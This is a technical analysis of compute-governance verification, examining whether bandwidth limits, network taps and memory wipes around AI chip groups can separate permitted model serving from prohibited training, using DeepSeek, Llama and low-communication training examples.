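Faster links also help little beyond a certain point. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a program that divides the experts into waves, so that a chip computes for one wave while the tokens for the next are in transit. Communication adds no time as long as it is faster than the computation. For each token and expert, the computation takes 6*hd* operations and the communication 3*h* bytes, where *h* is the width of the model and *d* the inner width of an expert. The ratio is 2*d*, or 6,144 operations per byte for V4-Pro, the largest model in the series. Each GB/s of bandwidth is therefore enough to support 6.1 trillion operations per second.

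By this rule, an H100 running at its full 8-bit speed of nearly 2,000 trillion operations per second needs about 320 GB/s. Its NVLink provides 450 GB/s in each direction, compared with 200 GB/s for the H800's NVLink and 50 GB/s for a 400-gigabit port. Chips run well below full speed during decode, so they need less bandwidth then. V4.1-Flash needs a third more bandwidth than V4-Pro for the same amount of computation because its experts are narrower.

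A badly designed network can still waste most of the chips' time. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulates the smaller V4-Flash model in 192 combinations of server layout, parallelism and network settings. On average, communication took 95.6% of the time. That average exaggerates the problem because it includes slow combinations that no sensible operator would choose, the slowest of which took 20 times as long as the fastest. But even the fastest combination took more than four times as long as the average computation time.

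The bandwidth a group needs also depends on how many requests it handles at once. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) analyses a V3-type model on 16 H20s in two servers, connected by a network that provides only 12.5 GB/s per chip. With 64 requests in progress, reading the weights takes about 10 milliseconds per step. If half the expert traffic crosses between the servers, the transfer adds only about 2 milliseconds. The slow network is adequate here, but the group is handling only four requests per chip.

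### Group sizes in practice

Several developers have published how many chips they use to hold one set of experts. Each group of chips in the table holds a complete copy of the model.

| Model | Hardware | Prefill group | Decode group |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, plan from 2024 | H800 | 32 | 320 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1, production in 2025 | H800 | 32 | 144 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, test from 2026 | GB300 NVL72 | 8 | 16 or 32 |
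| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, official set-up in 2026 | NVIDIA or Huawei | 2 to 8 | 64 to 128 |

In the 2025 production service, in addition to the shared expert, each prefill chip held nine routed experts per layer and each decode chip held two. Both the planned decode group and the real one were too large for the 128-chip pods that Scher and Thiergart proposed in 2024. The planned group was also larger than the 256-accelerator product that the US Commerce Department had described a year earlier.

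The figures for V4.1-Flash come from Leiphone's *DeepSeek 又一开源重器！深挖 DeepInfer 究竟藏着多少技术狠活？*, an article in the Chinese technology press about DeepInfer, the serving software that DeepSeek released in October 2026. DeepInfer is used in production, and Global Times' *DeepSeek announces open-sourcing inference framework DeepInfer to reduce compute costs, energy consumption* (2026) reports that a single cluster running it serves 155 trillion tokens per day.

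Prefill groups have shrunk a lot since V3, but decode groups are still large. One reason is that V4.1-Flash runs nearly all of a prompt through only the first half of its layers, so it uses 8 billion weights per token in prefill and 16 billion in decode (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026). Decode groups have to be larger to give each expert enough tokens. With 256 tokens on each chip, eight chips supply only 32 tokens for each of the model's 384 experts, while 64 chips supply 256.

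The V4-Pro test shows that operators don't have to fill a rack with one replica. *ISER-MoE* (2026) divided part of an NVL72 rack into one decode group and up to five prefill groups. The decode group had 16 chips when 2,626 or 1,152 requests were in progress, and 32 when 736 or 388 were. Requests per decode chip therefore fell from 164 at the highest load to 12 at the lowest. An operator that wants faster answers gives each chip fewer requests, and then needs more chips to keep the experts supplied with tokens.

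Manufacturers have extended fast links far beyond the eight-chip server. Huawei's CloudMatrix384 joins 384 processors. *Optimizing inference engine for large MoE language models* (Tan, 2025), a presentation by a Huawei director, gives the total bandwidth of these links as 269 TB/s, compared with 130 TB/s for NVL72. CloudMatrix384 has less bandwidth per processor, about 0.7 TB/s against 1.8 TB/s, but it connects more than five times as many processors. Huawei's engineers used DeepSeek's 32-chip and 144-chip groups as a reference when preparing to run the same models on it.

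AMD is following with Helios, a rack of 72 chips. AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026) lists the rack's total link bandwidth as 260 TB/s and its memory as 31 TB. Each chip can also connect to other racks at up to 2.4 terabits per second (300 GB/s). That is six times as fast as the 400-gigabit port that Scher and Thiergart treated as standard, and close to what an H100 at full speed would need for V4-Pro's expert traffic.

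### One server is still enough for many models

Claim 1, that a replica fits on a few chips, has held up better if it refers only to the minimum number needed. Developers now store weights in fewer bits. LMSYS (2026), an open-source AI group, added support in its serving software for DeepSeek-V4 models whose experts have 4-bit weights. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, 2.4 times as many as V3, but they take up only about a fifth more memory, a little over 800 GB. V3 needed at least nine 80 GB chips, while V4-Pro could just about fit on three of NVIDIA's 288 GB Rubin chips.

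V4.1-Flash is easier still. Its main part has 552 billion weights, or about 276 GB at 4 bits. Its lookup tables hold another 196 billion weights, but these don't have to be on the accelerators. The text alone determines which entries the model will need, so the program can fetch them from the server's ordinary memory in advance. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) gives a command for starting the model on eight GPUs this way, for texts of up to a million tokens.

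More memory per chip also weakens one reason for using large groups, which is that they free memory on each chip. Moving V3 from 16 chips to 144 freed about 36 GB on each chip, or 45% of its memory. Moving V4.1-Flash from eight chips to 64 frees about 30 GB on each chip, only a tenth of a Rubin chip's memory.

Older hardware can also serve the smaller models. Huang (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a*, ran the 284-billion-weight V4-Flash on four AMD MI250 processors. Each processor combines two GPU chips, and Huang used tensor parallelism across all eight chips. The system generated 89 tokens per second for a single request and a total of 1,327 tokens per second for 64 requests at once, or about 21 per user.

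The minimum is even lower. Zhao and colleagues mention that people have run the complete V3 model at nearly 20 tokens per second on a server that costs about $10,000 and has one consumer graphics card. Sparsity helps with a single user, because each token needs only a small part of the weights. In 2023, one card took 19 seconds per token to run a dense model with a quarter as many weights. Shavit's remark that people could run a copied model on consumer cards is therefore more accurate today than when he made it.

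### What a limit on group size would cost

If a rule limited operators to small groups of chips, most could still serve today's open models, but each chip would do less work. Li and colleagues measured this effect most cleanly, because they varied the group size without changing the chips, links or model. They ran the expert part of one V4.1-Flash layer on 8 to 64 chips of a GB200 NVL72 rack. The table gives the time in microseconds for the fastest program at each size.

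| Tokens per chip | 8 chips | 16 chips | 32 chips | 64 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 35 | 36 | 37 |
| 16 | 66 | 52 | 48 | 49 |
| 128 | 179 | 121 | 91 | 87 |

With 128 tokens per chip, the layer takes twice as long on eight chips as on 64, because each chip in the smaller group holds 48 experts and has to read nearly all of them, while each chip in the larger group holds only six. With a single token per chip, the larger group is no faster, because each chip has to read about six experts in either case. The larger group also doesn't help with very large batches, because the chips then spend most of their time on arithmetic, and the amount of arithmetic per chip is the same for both group sizes. A limit would therefore hardly affect prefill or a service with few users. It would most affect decode with many simultaneous users, as in a popular chatbot.

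Limiting the group size slows a whole model less than the table suggests, because attention takes the same time in a group of any size. Suppose that everything outside the expert part, including attention, takes as long as the expert part does on 64 chips. At 128 tokens per chip, a limit of eight chips would then make each step about 50% longer, so the operator would need 1.5 times as many chips to provide the same service. A limit of 16 would add 20%, and a limit of 32 only 3%. These figures leave out the memory that a larger group frees for the KV cache. Including it would have considerably raised the number of extra chips needed for V3 on 80 GB chips, but it matters much less on the newest chips.

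Comparisons of complete systems are harder to interpret. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports a test of GLM-5, a model with 744 billion weights, in which a server with eight B200s generated 340 tokens per second for one user. The best previous result was 181, on a GB300 NVL72 rack. The server ran TileRT, a program that avoids repeatedly starting and stopping separate jobs on the GPU. With only one request, the rack's extra links don't increase speed.

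However, TileRT can handle only one request at a time on each server. The next table compares it with an NVL72 set-up that serves 12. The totals count both prompt and answer tokens.

| GLM-5, prompts of about 8,000 tokens | Tokens per second, each user | Total tokens per second, each GPU |
|---|---|---|
| TileRT, eight B200s for decode | 340 | 160 |
| GB300 NVL72, 12 requests | 154 | 240 |

The rack processes 50% more tokens per chip but serves each user at less than half the speed. The two systems also differ in their chips, programs and number formats (8 bits for TileRT and 4 for the rack), so the size of the group is only one possible cause of these results. SemiAnalysis found that TileRT could be up to twice as fast as conventional programs at the same cost per output token.

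The choice of speed affects output much more than the differences in either comparison. In one configuration, SemiAnalysis found that raising the speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second per user cut each GPU's total output from 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. An operator under a strict limit on group size could recover much of the lost output by generating answers more slowly.

NVIDIA, which sells these racks, reports the largest advantage for them. It cites InferenceX tests in which a GB200 NVL72 ran V4-Pro at over 150 tokens per second per user, with 30 times as much output per watt as the older H200 at a similar speed. The GB200 is a newer and faster chip, so it's unclear from this figure how much of the gain comes from joining 72 of them.

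A limit on the number of chips would also affect chip generations very differently. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, which is too little for V4-Pro even at 4 bits. Their owner would have to keep some of the weights in ordinary memory and run the model much more slowly. Eight Rubin chips have 2,304 GB, enough for the same model and about 1,500 GB of KV cache.

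## Where must the boundary around serving chips now be drawn?

Scher and Thiergart's limit of 1 megabit per second around each 128-chip pod depends on Claim 3, that separate replicas hardly need to communicate. This is still true of complete copies of a model that handle their own requests. But many operators now run prefill and decode on different groups of chips, and the data passing between the groups is tens of thousands of times larger than the text. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX v2*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek all serve models this way. A boundary with a strict bandwidth limit therefore has to enclose both groups.

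### What passes between groups of chips

The KV cache accounts for most of this data. For each token, Llama 3.1 405B stores eight keys and eight values in each of its 126 layers, and each key or value consists of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, this comes to

126 × 16 × 128 × 2 bytes ≈ 516 KB per token.

DeepSeek-V3 compresses each token's keys and values into 576 numbers per layer, or only about 70 KB across its 61 layers. The token itself takes up about 2 bytes.

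The table shows how long different items take to cross a boundary at Scher and Thiergart's limit and at 1 gigabit per second. The second, higher limit comes from *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, Lucid Computing's description of its own design.

| Item | Size | At 1 Mbit/s | At 1 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-token prompt, as text | 2 KB | 16 ms | 0.016 ms |
| KV cache for that prompt, DeepSeek-V3 | 70 MB | 9 minutes | 0.6 s |
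| KV cache for that prompt, Llama 3.1 405B | 516 MB | 69 minutes | 4 s |
| One image | 1 MB | 8 s | 8 ms |
| DeepSeek-V3's weights at 8 bits | 671 GB | 62 days | 1.5 hours |

Operators often keep a KV cache after answering a request, so the chips don't have to process the same text again when the user sends another message. If several groups of chips share one store of caches, every reused cache has to cross a boundary. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* cites average traffic of about 3 GB/s and peaks of about 40 GB/s for DeepSeek's storage system. Even the average is 24,000 times Scher and Thiergart's limit.

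Weights cross the boundary when an operator loads or replaces a model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that the operator could first put the weights on a server that the verifier trusts. Once the verifier confirms that the model is allowed, the server could send it to the chips at full speed. Alternatively, the verifier could limit total traffic over a longer period.

Reinforcement learning needs new weights much more often, because it alternates between generating answers and adjusting the model. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that developers would often have to upload new versions of the model to the serving chips, and that a bandwidth limit could make this slow. A verifier may welcome the delay, since reinforcement learning is a form of training.

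Images and video also need more bandwidth than text. Lucid estimates that a rack of 72 chips takes in at most 5 to 6 MB/s, including internet protocol overhead, when requests contain only text, but 30 to 60 MB/s when many contain images.

Even text can take up far more than 2 bytes per token. In OpenAI's streaming format, each token is sent in a separate message of about 250 bytes. Cankaya calculates that 256 H100-class chips serving DeepSeek's model would send out 96 MB/s in this format, compared with less than 1 MB/s at 2 bytes per token. The operator can easily avoid this by adding the formatting after the tokens have left the pod.

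### A boundary between prefill and decode

Suppose a verifier places the 125 KB/s limit between a prefill group and a decode group. The connection could carry 62,500 tokens per second as text. As KV cache, it could carry only

125 KB/s ÷ 70 KB ≈ 1.8 tokens per second

for DeepSeek-V3, and about one token every four seconds for Llama. A user with a 1,000-token prompt would wait at least nine minutes for V3 to start its answer.

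Raising the limit enough for inference would also leave room for training. DeepSeek reported that each of its eight-chip prefill servers handled about 73,700 prompt tokens per second, including tokens already cached in storage. Sending the KV cache for all of them to the decode groups takes about 5.2 GB/s per server, or 0.65 GB/s per chip. In Scher and Thiergart's Llama example, ordinary gradient synchronisation takes about 1 GB/s per chip. A limit high enough for DeepSeek's service would let that training run continue at almost two-thirds of its normal speed. The two figures come from different models, but they are too close for a verifier to distinguish training from inference by the amount of traffic at this boundary.

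The direction of traffic is a better clue. The KV cache of a new prompt travels only from prefill to decode, whereas every group in an ordinary training run must both send and receive gradients. A verifier could allow fast traffic out of prefill groups and into decode groups, and keep the opposite directions slow. This would be harder with a shared cache store, because the decode chips may need to save the cache for their answers there for the prefill chips to use when the user replies.

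### How much training fits inside the pod

If the boundary encloses the prefill group, the decode group and their cache store, only requests and answers need to cross it, and the verifier can again set a low bandwidth limit. But the pod must then be larger. DeepSeek's 2025 service used 32 chips in each prefill group and 144 in each decode group, so the smallest pod with one of each would have 176 chips.

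Training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, according to DeepSeek's technical report. If 176 of the same chips worked as efficiently as the 2,048 that DeepSeek used, they could repeat the run in less than two years. A pod large enough to serve V3 the way DeepSeek does could therefore also train it, though slowly.

With newer hardware, a boundary around fewer chips can enclose both the prefill and decode groups. In the 2026 test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the prefill groups and the decode group were in one NVL72 rack. The official set-up for V4.1-Flash starts at 64 decode chips, which would leave room for eight prefill chips in such a rack. At 128 decode chips, the service would no longer fit in one rack.

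These chips are also faster, so a pod with fewer of them can still do more training. Lucid assumes that a GB200 rack with 72 chips can train at 2.88 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, almost six times the speed of Scher and Thiergart's 128 H100s. The next table compares what different boundaries would allow, assuming that training takes 20 bytes of memory per weight, the amount implied by the 102 H100s needed to hold Llama's full training state.

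| Boundary | High-bandwidth memory | Largest model that fits for training | Time to repeat Llama 3.1 405B's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 80 GB | 4 billion weights | does not fit |
| Server with 8 H100s | 640 GB | 32 billion weights | does not fit |
| Pod of 128 H100s | 10 TB | 510 billion weights | about 25 years |
| GB200 rack with 72 chips | 13.5 TB | 675 billion weights | about 4 years |
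| Cluster of 16,000 H100s | 1,280 TB | 64 trillion weights | about 2 months |

An operator could train a model larger than these sizes by storing some numbers less precisely or by moving part of the training state to ordinary memory.

### Boundaries around a chip or a server

A strict limit around every chip would leave the least room for training, but it would also rule out tensor and expert parallelism. An operator could serve only models that fit on one chip. Some proposals avoid this by monitoring what the chip does instead of limiting its links. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives as examples secure areas within the processor, additional chips that observe memory traffic, and tamper-proof enclosures. Such devices could provide evidence about the computation, but both sides would have to trust hardware that is very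 difficult to inspect.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that in 2026 Amodo, an engineering company, built a prototype that limits the bandwidth of one tray, a removable unit that holds a few of a rack's chips. The prototype uses data processing units, which are network cards with their own processors. Sarbakysh and Moskvin think the prototype's success makes bandwidth limits more credible as a verification method.

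The effect of such a device depends on what other links connect the chips. Limiting the network cards of a standard server creates a group of eight chips, which can serve many current open models, though less efficiently than a larger group. In an NVL72 rack, the trays also exchange data over NVLink, which bypasses the network cards. If a verifier limited every tray's network cards but not NVLink, the 72 chips could still work together as one group, so the boundary would be around the whole rack.

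### Lucid's boundary around the rack

Lucid proposes to make each 72-chip rack a separate pod. A device called a traffic shaper would limit the rack's outside connection to 1 gigabit per second in each direction, averaged over a minute. Like Scher and Thiergart's switch, it would control only the amount of traffic. Lucid has not yet built the system or had anyone try to defeat it.

The rack is meant to serve a sparse model with 6 trillion weights, which is Lucid's guess at the size of a current leading model. At 8 bits per weight, the model would fill 6 TB of the rack's 13.5 TB of high-bandwidth memory. Lucid estimates that the rack could read up to 450,000 prompt tokens per second or write about 100,000 answer tokens per second. The 125 MB/s limit on the rack's connection is at least twice what Lucid expects the most demanding mixture of text and images to need. Per chip, that is about 1,800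 times Scher and Thiergart's limit. Even so, prefill and decode would have to stay in the same rack, because the connection could carry the KV cache of only about 1,800 V3 tokens per second.

Lucid would also restrict the rack to accepting requests and returning answers. If a model needed to search the web or run code, a program outside the rack would do so and send back the result as a new request. Lucid predicts that this would be fairly easy for ordinary text services but much more disruptive for researchers who need to change software or examine a model while it is running.

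Every request would go through a router that picks a rack at random, to prevent racks from forming a stable pipeline in which each holds part of a larger model. But a user's next message would then usually reach a rack without the conversation's KV cache, and that rack would have to process the entire conversation again. In a conversation with 20 turns that each add 1,000 tokens, the racks would process 210,000 tokens instead of 20,000. Lucid includes this reprocessing in its traffic estimates but says that the effect on performance needs more research.

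The design is meant to prevent training models larger than those the racks already serve. Lucid estimates that training a model with 60 trillion weights would take at least 350 times as many GPU-hours as normal. The estimate comes from an analysis Lucid generated with Anthropic's Claude, not from an experiment. It depends heavily on the size of the model, whose training state would fill the high-bandwidth memory of at least 36 racks. The design does not address training a model that fits in one rack, or fine-tuning and reinforcement learning within a rack.

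The estimated factor of 350 would fall to 35 with a limit of 10 gigabits per second. It would also be smaller if the operator could choose which racks each router serves, so Lucid recommends that auditors supervise a random assignment and repeat it regularly. Auditors would also have to check how much storage each rack contains.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, also draws the boundary at the rack. It proposes removing the fast network between racks.

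### Recording what crosses the boundary

A verifier that examines the content of traffic doesn't need to restrict the traffic's speed. A network tap copies the data on a cable without interrupting it. The tap hashes each piece of data and sends the hash and a timestamp to the verifier, while the operator keeps the data. Later, the verifier can ask the operator to submit the data behind selected hashes to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks the result.

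The verifier can then ask more detailed questions. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that a bandwidth limit can't distinguish between inference with two different models. By contrast, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* lists checking that operators serve only approved models as a possible use of recorded traffic. To keep the cost down, the secure facility would examine only a random sample of the records.

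In a paper published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in April 2026, Cankaya and colleagues draw the boundary around a whole data centre. A gateway on its outside connection would hash everything that enters or leaves. Inside, the operator could arrange replicas, prefill groups and cache stores in any way and use every link at full speed. This boundary permits all forms of serving, but it also leaves enough chips connected for the largest training runs.

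The gateway does not directly prevent such training, but Cankaya and colleagues want it to stop the operator from secretly getting the results out. Everything that leaves must match a declared computation, so an undeclared model should have no way to leave. They also suggest additional taps inside the data centre. Guards or cameras would also have to ensure that there is no other connection to the outside.

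Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator with 100,000 H100-class chips, each generating 2,000 tokens per second, would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes of data per year. Hard drives for this amount would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. The estimate assumes that the operator keeps about 200 bytes of formatting for every token, so the true amount could be far smaller.

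Neither side has to trust the other's equipment. An optical splitter, a passive component that divides the light in a fibre, gives the operator a copy of everything the gateway sends to the verifier. The operator can therefore confirm that the gateway sends only hashes. The gateway also rewrites unused fields in network messages and sends messages on a fixed schedule, so that neither their format nor their timing can carry hidden information.

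The main weakness is that the secure facility has to accept some answers that don't exactly match its own, because small differences in how chips round numbers can change a model's output. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that this tolerance could allow about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token, or 40 megabits per second for a busy cluster of 200,000 chips. They recommend software that makes inference exactly repeatable, and detailed records of how the operator ran each request. DeepSeek has released software for repeatable inference with its V4 models, reportedly with little loss of speed.

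### Taps at other levels

Cankaya's separate study of network taps compares several places where a verifier could install them. A tap records traffic that reaches its level of the network, including traffic bound for higher levels, but misses traffic that stays below it.

Taps on the outside connection are very cheap because it carries so little traffic. Cankaya estimates about 600 gigabits per second for a data centre with 200,000 chips. Even if the true figure were 100 times higher, the equipment would cost about $885,000, or 0.01% of the cost of a large data centre. Taps on the storage network would add 0.3 to 0.5%. These taps could record which models and datasets the chips load and when the chips save new weights.

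The network between groups of chips carries too much data to record in full. For a group of 256 chips, Cankaya suggests putting a splitter on each outside link and using an optical switch to examine one randomly chosen link at a time. This would capture about 0.01% of the traffic and cost around 0.2% of the price of the group. Even such a small sample can be informative. For example, a piece of KV cache depends on all the text before it, so the verifier can check it against the request that the operator declared. With these taps, a prefill group and a decode group can be on opposite sides of the boundary. The KV cache sent between them would exceed a bandwidth limit, but the verifier can use it as additional evidence.

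But taps outside a group of chips reveal less as the group grows. NVLink in an NVL72 rack runs over copper cables, which an optical splitter can't tap. A verifier would need the manufacturer's help, and Cankaya expects at least a year of preparation before production could start. Google connects more than 9,000 of its TPUs in one pod. A leading-edge training run could take place entirely inside a pod without crossing a tap between pods, so the verifier would have to rely on taps at the storage network and the outside connection.

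### Erasing what is inside

Another safeguard limits how long a group of chips can keep the results of undeclared work. The operator periodically erases all the chips' memory, then reloads only approved software and weights. In Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes*, the verifier sends a starting number, which the chips must use to calculate enough data to fill their memory. The verifier then requests the contents of random locations and allows so little time that the chips can answer only if they have stored the data.

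Amodo Design estimates from tests on H200 hardware that erasing one GB200 tray, excluding its disks, would take 43 minutes. Erasing the disks too could bring the total to more than 24 hours. A small amount of memory holding software such as drivers would not be erased.

Such erasures would make long training runs inside a pod much harder, especially with a slow outside connection. At 1 megabit per second, copying a model of V3's size out of the pod would take 62 days, so a daily erasure would remove nearly all of an undeclared run's progress. At Lucid's limit, copying the same model out would take an hour and a half. The bandwidth limit also determines how quickly the pod can return to work, since the operator has to reload the approved model. Keeping the disks outside the pod would avoid the slowest part of the erasure, but any weights or KV caches on them would then have to cross the boundary.

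## Can a bandwidth limit still separate training from inference?

In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a bandwidth limit on a small cluster. Training sent 2 to 3 GB/s between two servers and text inference sent about 10 KB/s, so a limit of 1 MB/s separated them easily. The separation is less clear for a large service. They estimate that 72 GPUs serving DeepSeek-R1 exchange more than 1 MB/s of text with the outside, and some recent training runs over the internet sent out little more than that.

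### The July 2026 prototype

Each server had two 80 GB A100s. The two chips exchanged data over PCIe at about 32 GB/s, without NVLink, and a 100-gigabit Ethernet link (12.5 GB/s) joined the servers. A small program on each server read the network counters every 15 seconds and sent the readings to a database, which raised an alarm when traffic exceeded a set threshold. Most of the published figures are five-minute averages of about 20 readings.

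As examples of prohibited work, Sarbakysh and Moskvin fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on web text for 400 steps, then fine-tuned a small sparse model in much the same way. Both runs spread the model over all four chips, so weights as well as gradients crossed the Ethernet link at every step. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B with DiLoCo. For permitted work, they used Llama 2 70B to answer questions, Stable Diffusion XL to make images and Wan2.2 to make five-second videos.

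| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 GB/s |
| DiLoCo training | bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s, almost nothing in between |
| Images, one request every two seconds | peaks near 700 KB/s |
| Text | about 10 KB/s |

Video caused less traffic than images because each clip took much longer to compute.

From these results, Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed a limit of 1 MB/s, eight times the limit in Scher and Thiergart's 2024 example. A second alarm goes off if more than 2 GB crosses the link in an hour. An image service running at its peak rate for an hour would stay under the first threshold but trigger the second, because it would transfer 2.5 GB.

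They estimate that a company's engineers could install such a system in a couple of person-weeks. The Prover would run the Verifier's monitoring program and attest that it covers every link and that nobody has altered its reports. But the program runs on the Prover's own servers, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version "trivially spoofable". An evader could also send its traffic between two readings, and then only the hourly total would reveal it. Equipment that enforces the limit, instead of reporting on it, would avoid this timing problem.

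### What two servers could not show

Sarbakysh and Moskvin served Llama 2 70B on a single server. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up 140 GB of the server's 160 GB, so no expert traffic or KV cache had to cross the Ethernet link. In DeepSeek's 2025 service, each decode chip sent about 22 GB/s to other chips, roughly ten times the prototype's training traffic. The test therefore applies only to a boundary that contains a whole replica of the model.

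The text figure also reflects a light load, because the servers received only about one request every two seconds, far fewer than a commercial operator would send to expensive chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe their cluster as unrealistic and want to repeat the tests on newer hardware. They also left out the small research experiments that occupy many chips at AI companies, and other work such as weather simulation, either of which might legitimately need fast links.

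### The gap for a large sparse model

To estimate the gap for a real service, Sarbakysh and Moskvin used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights. At two bytes each, its gradients take up 1.34 TB. If a training step takes ten seconds, each replica has to send 134 GB/s and receive as much. For serving, they took a high figure of 10,000 tokens per second per GPU. At two bytes per token, a unit of 72 GPUs then needs

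72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 1.44 MB/s.

The next table compares these figures with Scher and Thiergart's. Its last two rows use their 2024 assumption that low-communication methods could reduce training traffic 10,000-fold.

| | 2024 estimate | 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.1 405B, dense | DeepSeek-R1, sparse |
| Chips inside the boundary | 128 | 72 |
| Ordinary training, each direction | 131 GB/s | 134 GB/s |
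| Serving text | 85 KB/s | 1.44 MB/s |
| Ratio of training to serving | 1.5 million | 93,000 |
| Low-communication training | 13.1 MB/s | 13.4 MB/s |
| Ratio of that training to serving | about 150 | about 9 |

The comparison is rough because the models and the groups of chips differ, and ten seconds is only a typical order of magnitude for a training step. But the training figures are almost identical, so nearly all of the change comes from serving. Serving traffic per chip has grown 30-fold. Part of this growth comes from sparse models, which are faster to serve. But their gradients are no smaller, because training has to update all the weights.

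This service would need 1.44 MB/s, more than 11 times the bandwidth that Scher and Thiergart's limit allows. It would also exceed Sarbakysh and Moskvin's own limit of 1 MB/s, which would let the 72 GPUs exchange only 500,000 of their 720,000 tokens per second. The top of the range they suggest as a default, 10 megabits per second (1.25 MB/s), would also be too low.

A treaty can't set a permanent bandwidth limit, because the limit has to follow serving throughput, which depends on the model, the chips and the software. Sarbakysh and Moskvin would let a Prover negotiate a higher limit by demonstrating that it needs one. This gives operators a reason to exaggerate their throughput, and each increase in the limit gives an evader more bandwidth for training.

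Better text compression would avoid this problem. At one bit per token, which Scher and Thiergart thought was probably achievable, the same service would need only 90 KB/s. Low-communication training would again need about 150 times that bandwidth.

### Training with less communication

In the prototype's DiLoCo test, the two servers exchanged updates only every 500 steps, which reduced total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The monitoring program still detected the run easily, because each exchange caused a burst of traffic more than a hundred times the limit.

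Newer methods spread out these bursts. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team at Google, 2026) divided a model's weights into 24 parts and exchanged one part at each step while training continued. This makes the traffic fairly steady, so a verifier has to judge it by its average rate. In a simulation with a 5-billion-weight model, eight data centres and one-second steps, ordinary training needed 198 gigabits per second to keep the chips busy 95% of the time, while the new method needed 0.84 gigabits per second (105 MB/s) with updates compressed to 4 bits per value.

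*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also trained a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronisation. In separate tests on models with up to 9 billion weights, the quality matched that of ordinary training. This is strong evidence that developers can train over ordinary connections between data centres, but the connections Google used are more than 170 times as fast as the 1.44 MB/s in the DeepSeek-R1 example.

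Updates are hard to compress below 4 bits per value. When the Google team reduced the updates of a 2-billion-weight model from 16 bits per value to 4, its validation loss (error on held-out text) rose by only 0.09%, but it rose by 32% with 2 bits and 83% with 1 bit. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated training over long-distance fibre and estimated that it needs 1 to 5 bits per value, but the simulations used very small models.

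Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, got around this obstacle by sending only a few of the values. They trained a dense model with 72 billion weights over the internet, with participants who could join and leave at any time. Each participant had at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips. After every 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, each participant's software divided its update into blocks of 4,096 values and sent the 64 largest from each block. Each sent value took up 14 bits, 12 for its position and 2 for its size. The software kept a record of what it left out and added most of it to later updates.

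By this method the whole update comes to

72 billion ÷ 64 × 14 bits ≈ 2 GB,

compared with 288 GB for uncompressed values of four bytes each. Exchanging updates took another 70 seconds on average, so each participant sent about 2 GB every 21 minutes, or 1.6 MB/s.

This rate is almost the same as the text traffic of the 72 GPUs serving DeepSeek-R1. But the comparison understates the difference between training and inference, because a training participant had far fewer chips. Eight GPUs serving text at the same speed per GPU would need only 160 KB/s, a tenth of the training rate. Each participant also received much more data than it sent, because it downloaded all the others' updates. With 20 participants, that is about 37 GB per round, or 29 MB/s. A limit in both directions would therefore slow this design much more than a limit on outgoing data alone. A central server could average the updates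 and return one result, but it would have to compress that result again, because the participants select different values to send.

The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text. It did somewhat worse than Llama 2 70B on several tests of common sense. The training run used about an eightieth as much computation as Llama 3.1 405B's, so it was still far smaller than the runs most proposals aim to prevent.

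For small models, the method already fits under the prototype's limit. Lidin and colleagues cite an earlier run that used it to train an 8-billion-weight model on groups of eight H200s, with 4.5 minutes of computing between exchanges. With the same compression, each update would be about 220 MB, and each group would send less than 0.8 MB/s on average. If only two groups took part, each would also receive data at no more than that rate. The hourly total of 2.8 GB would still set off the alarm, which has a threshold of 2 GB. The prototype's easy success against DiLoCo therefore shows that the limit stops a basic version of the method, but it is little evidence about compressed versions.

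### What a limit does to a larger run

Larger models have larger updates, so a bandwidth limit slows large runs more than small ones. Without a limit, repeating the training of Llama 3.1 405B on 20 GB200 racks of 72 chips each, with one training replica per rack, would take about two and a half months. Each step would last about seven seconds.

The table estimates how many times longer the run would take with a bandwidth limit around each rack. It assumes that a server elsewhere averages the updates and that the racks keep computing while they send. The first column of results uses the compression and interval from Covenant-72B, which for this model means sending 11 GB every 30 steps. The second uses Scher and Thiergart's more pessimistic assumption of about 8 GB every 100 steps.

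| Limit in each direction | As in Covenant-72B | As Scher and Thiergart assumed |
|---|---|---|
| 125 KB/s, the 2024 example | 420 times | 93 times |
| 1 MB/s, the 2026 prototype | 53 times | 12 times |
| 1.44 MB/s, serving DeepSeek-R1 | 37 times | 8 times |
| 125 MB/s, Lucid's design | no slowdown | no slowdown |

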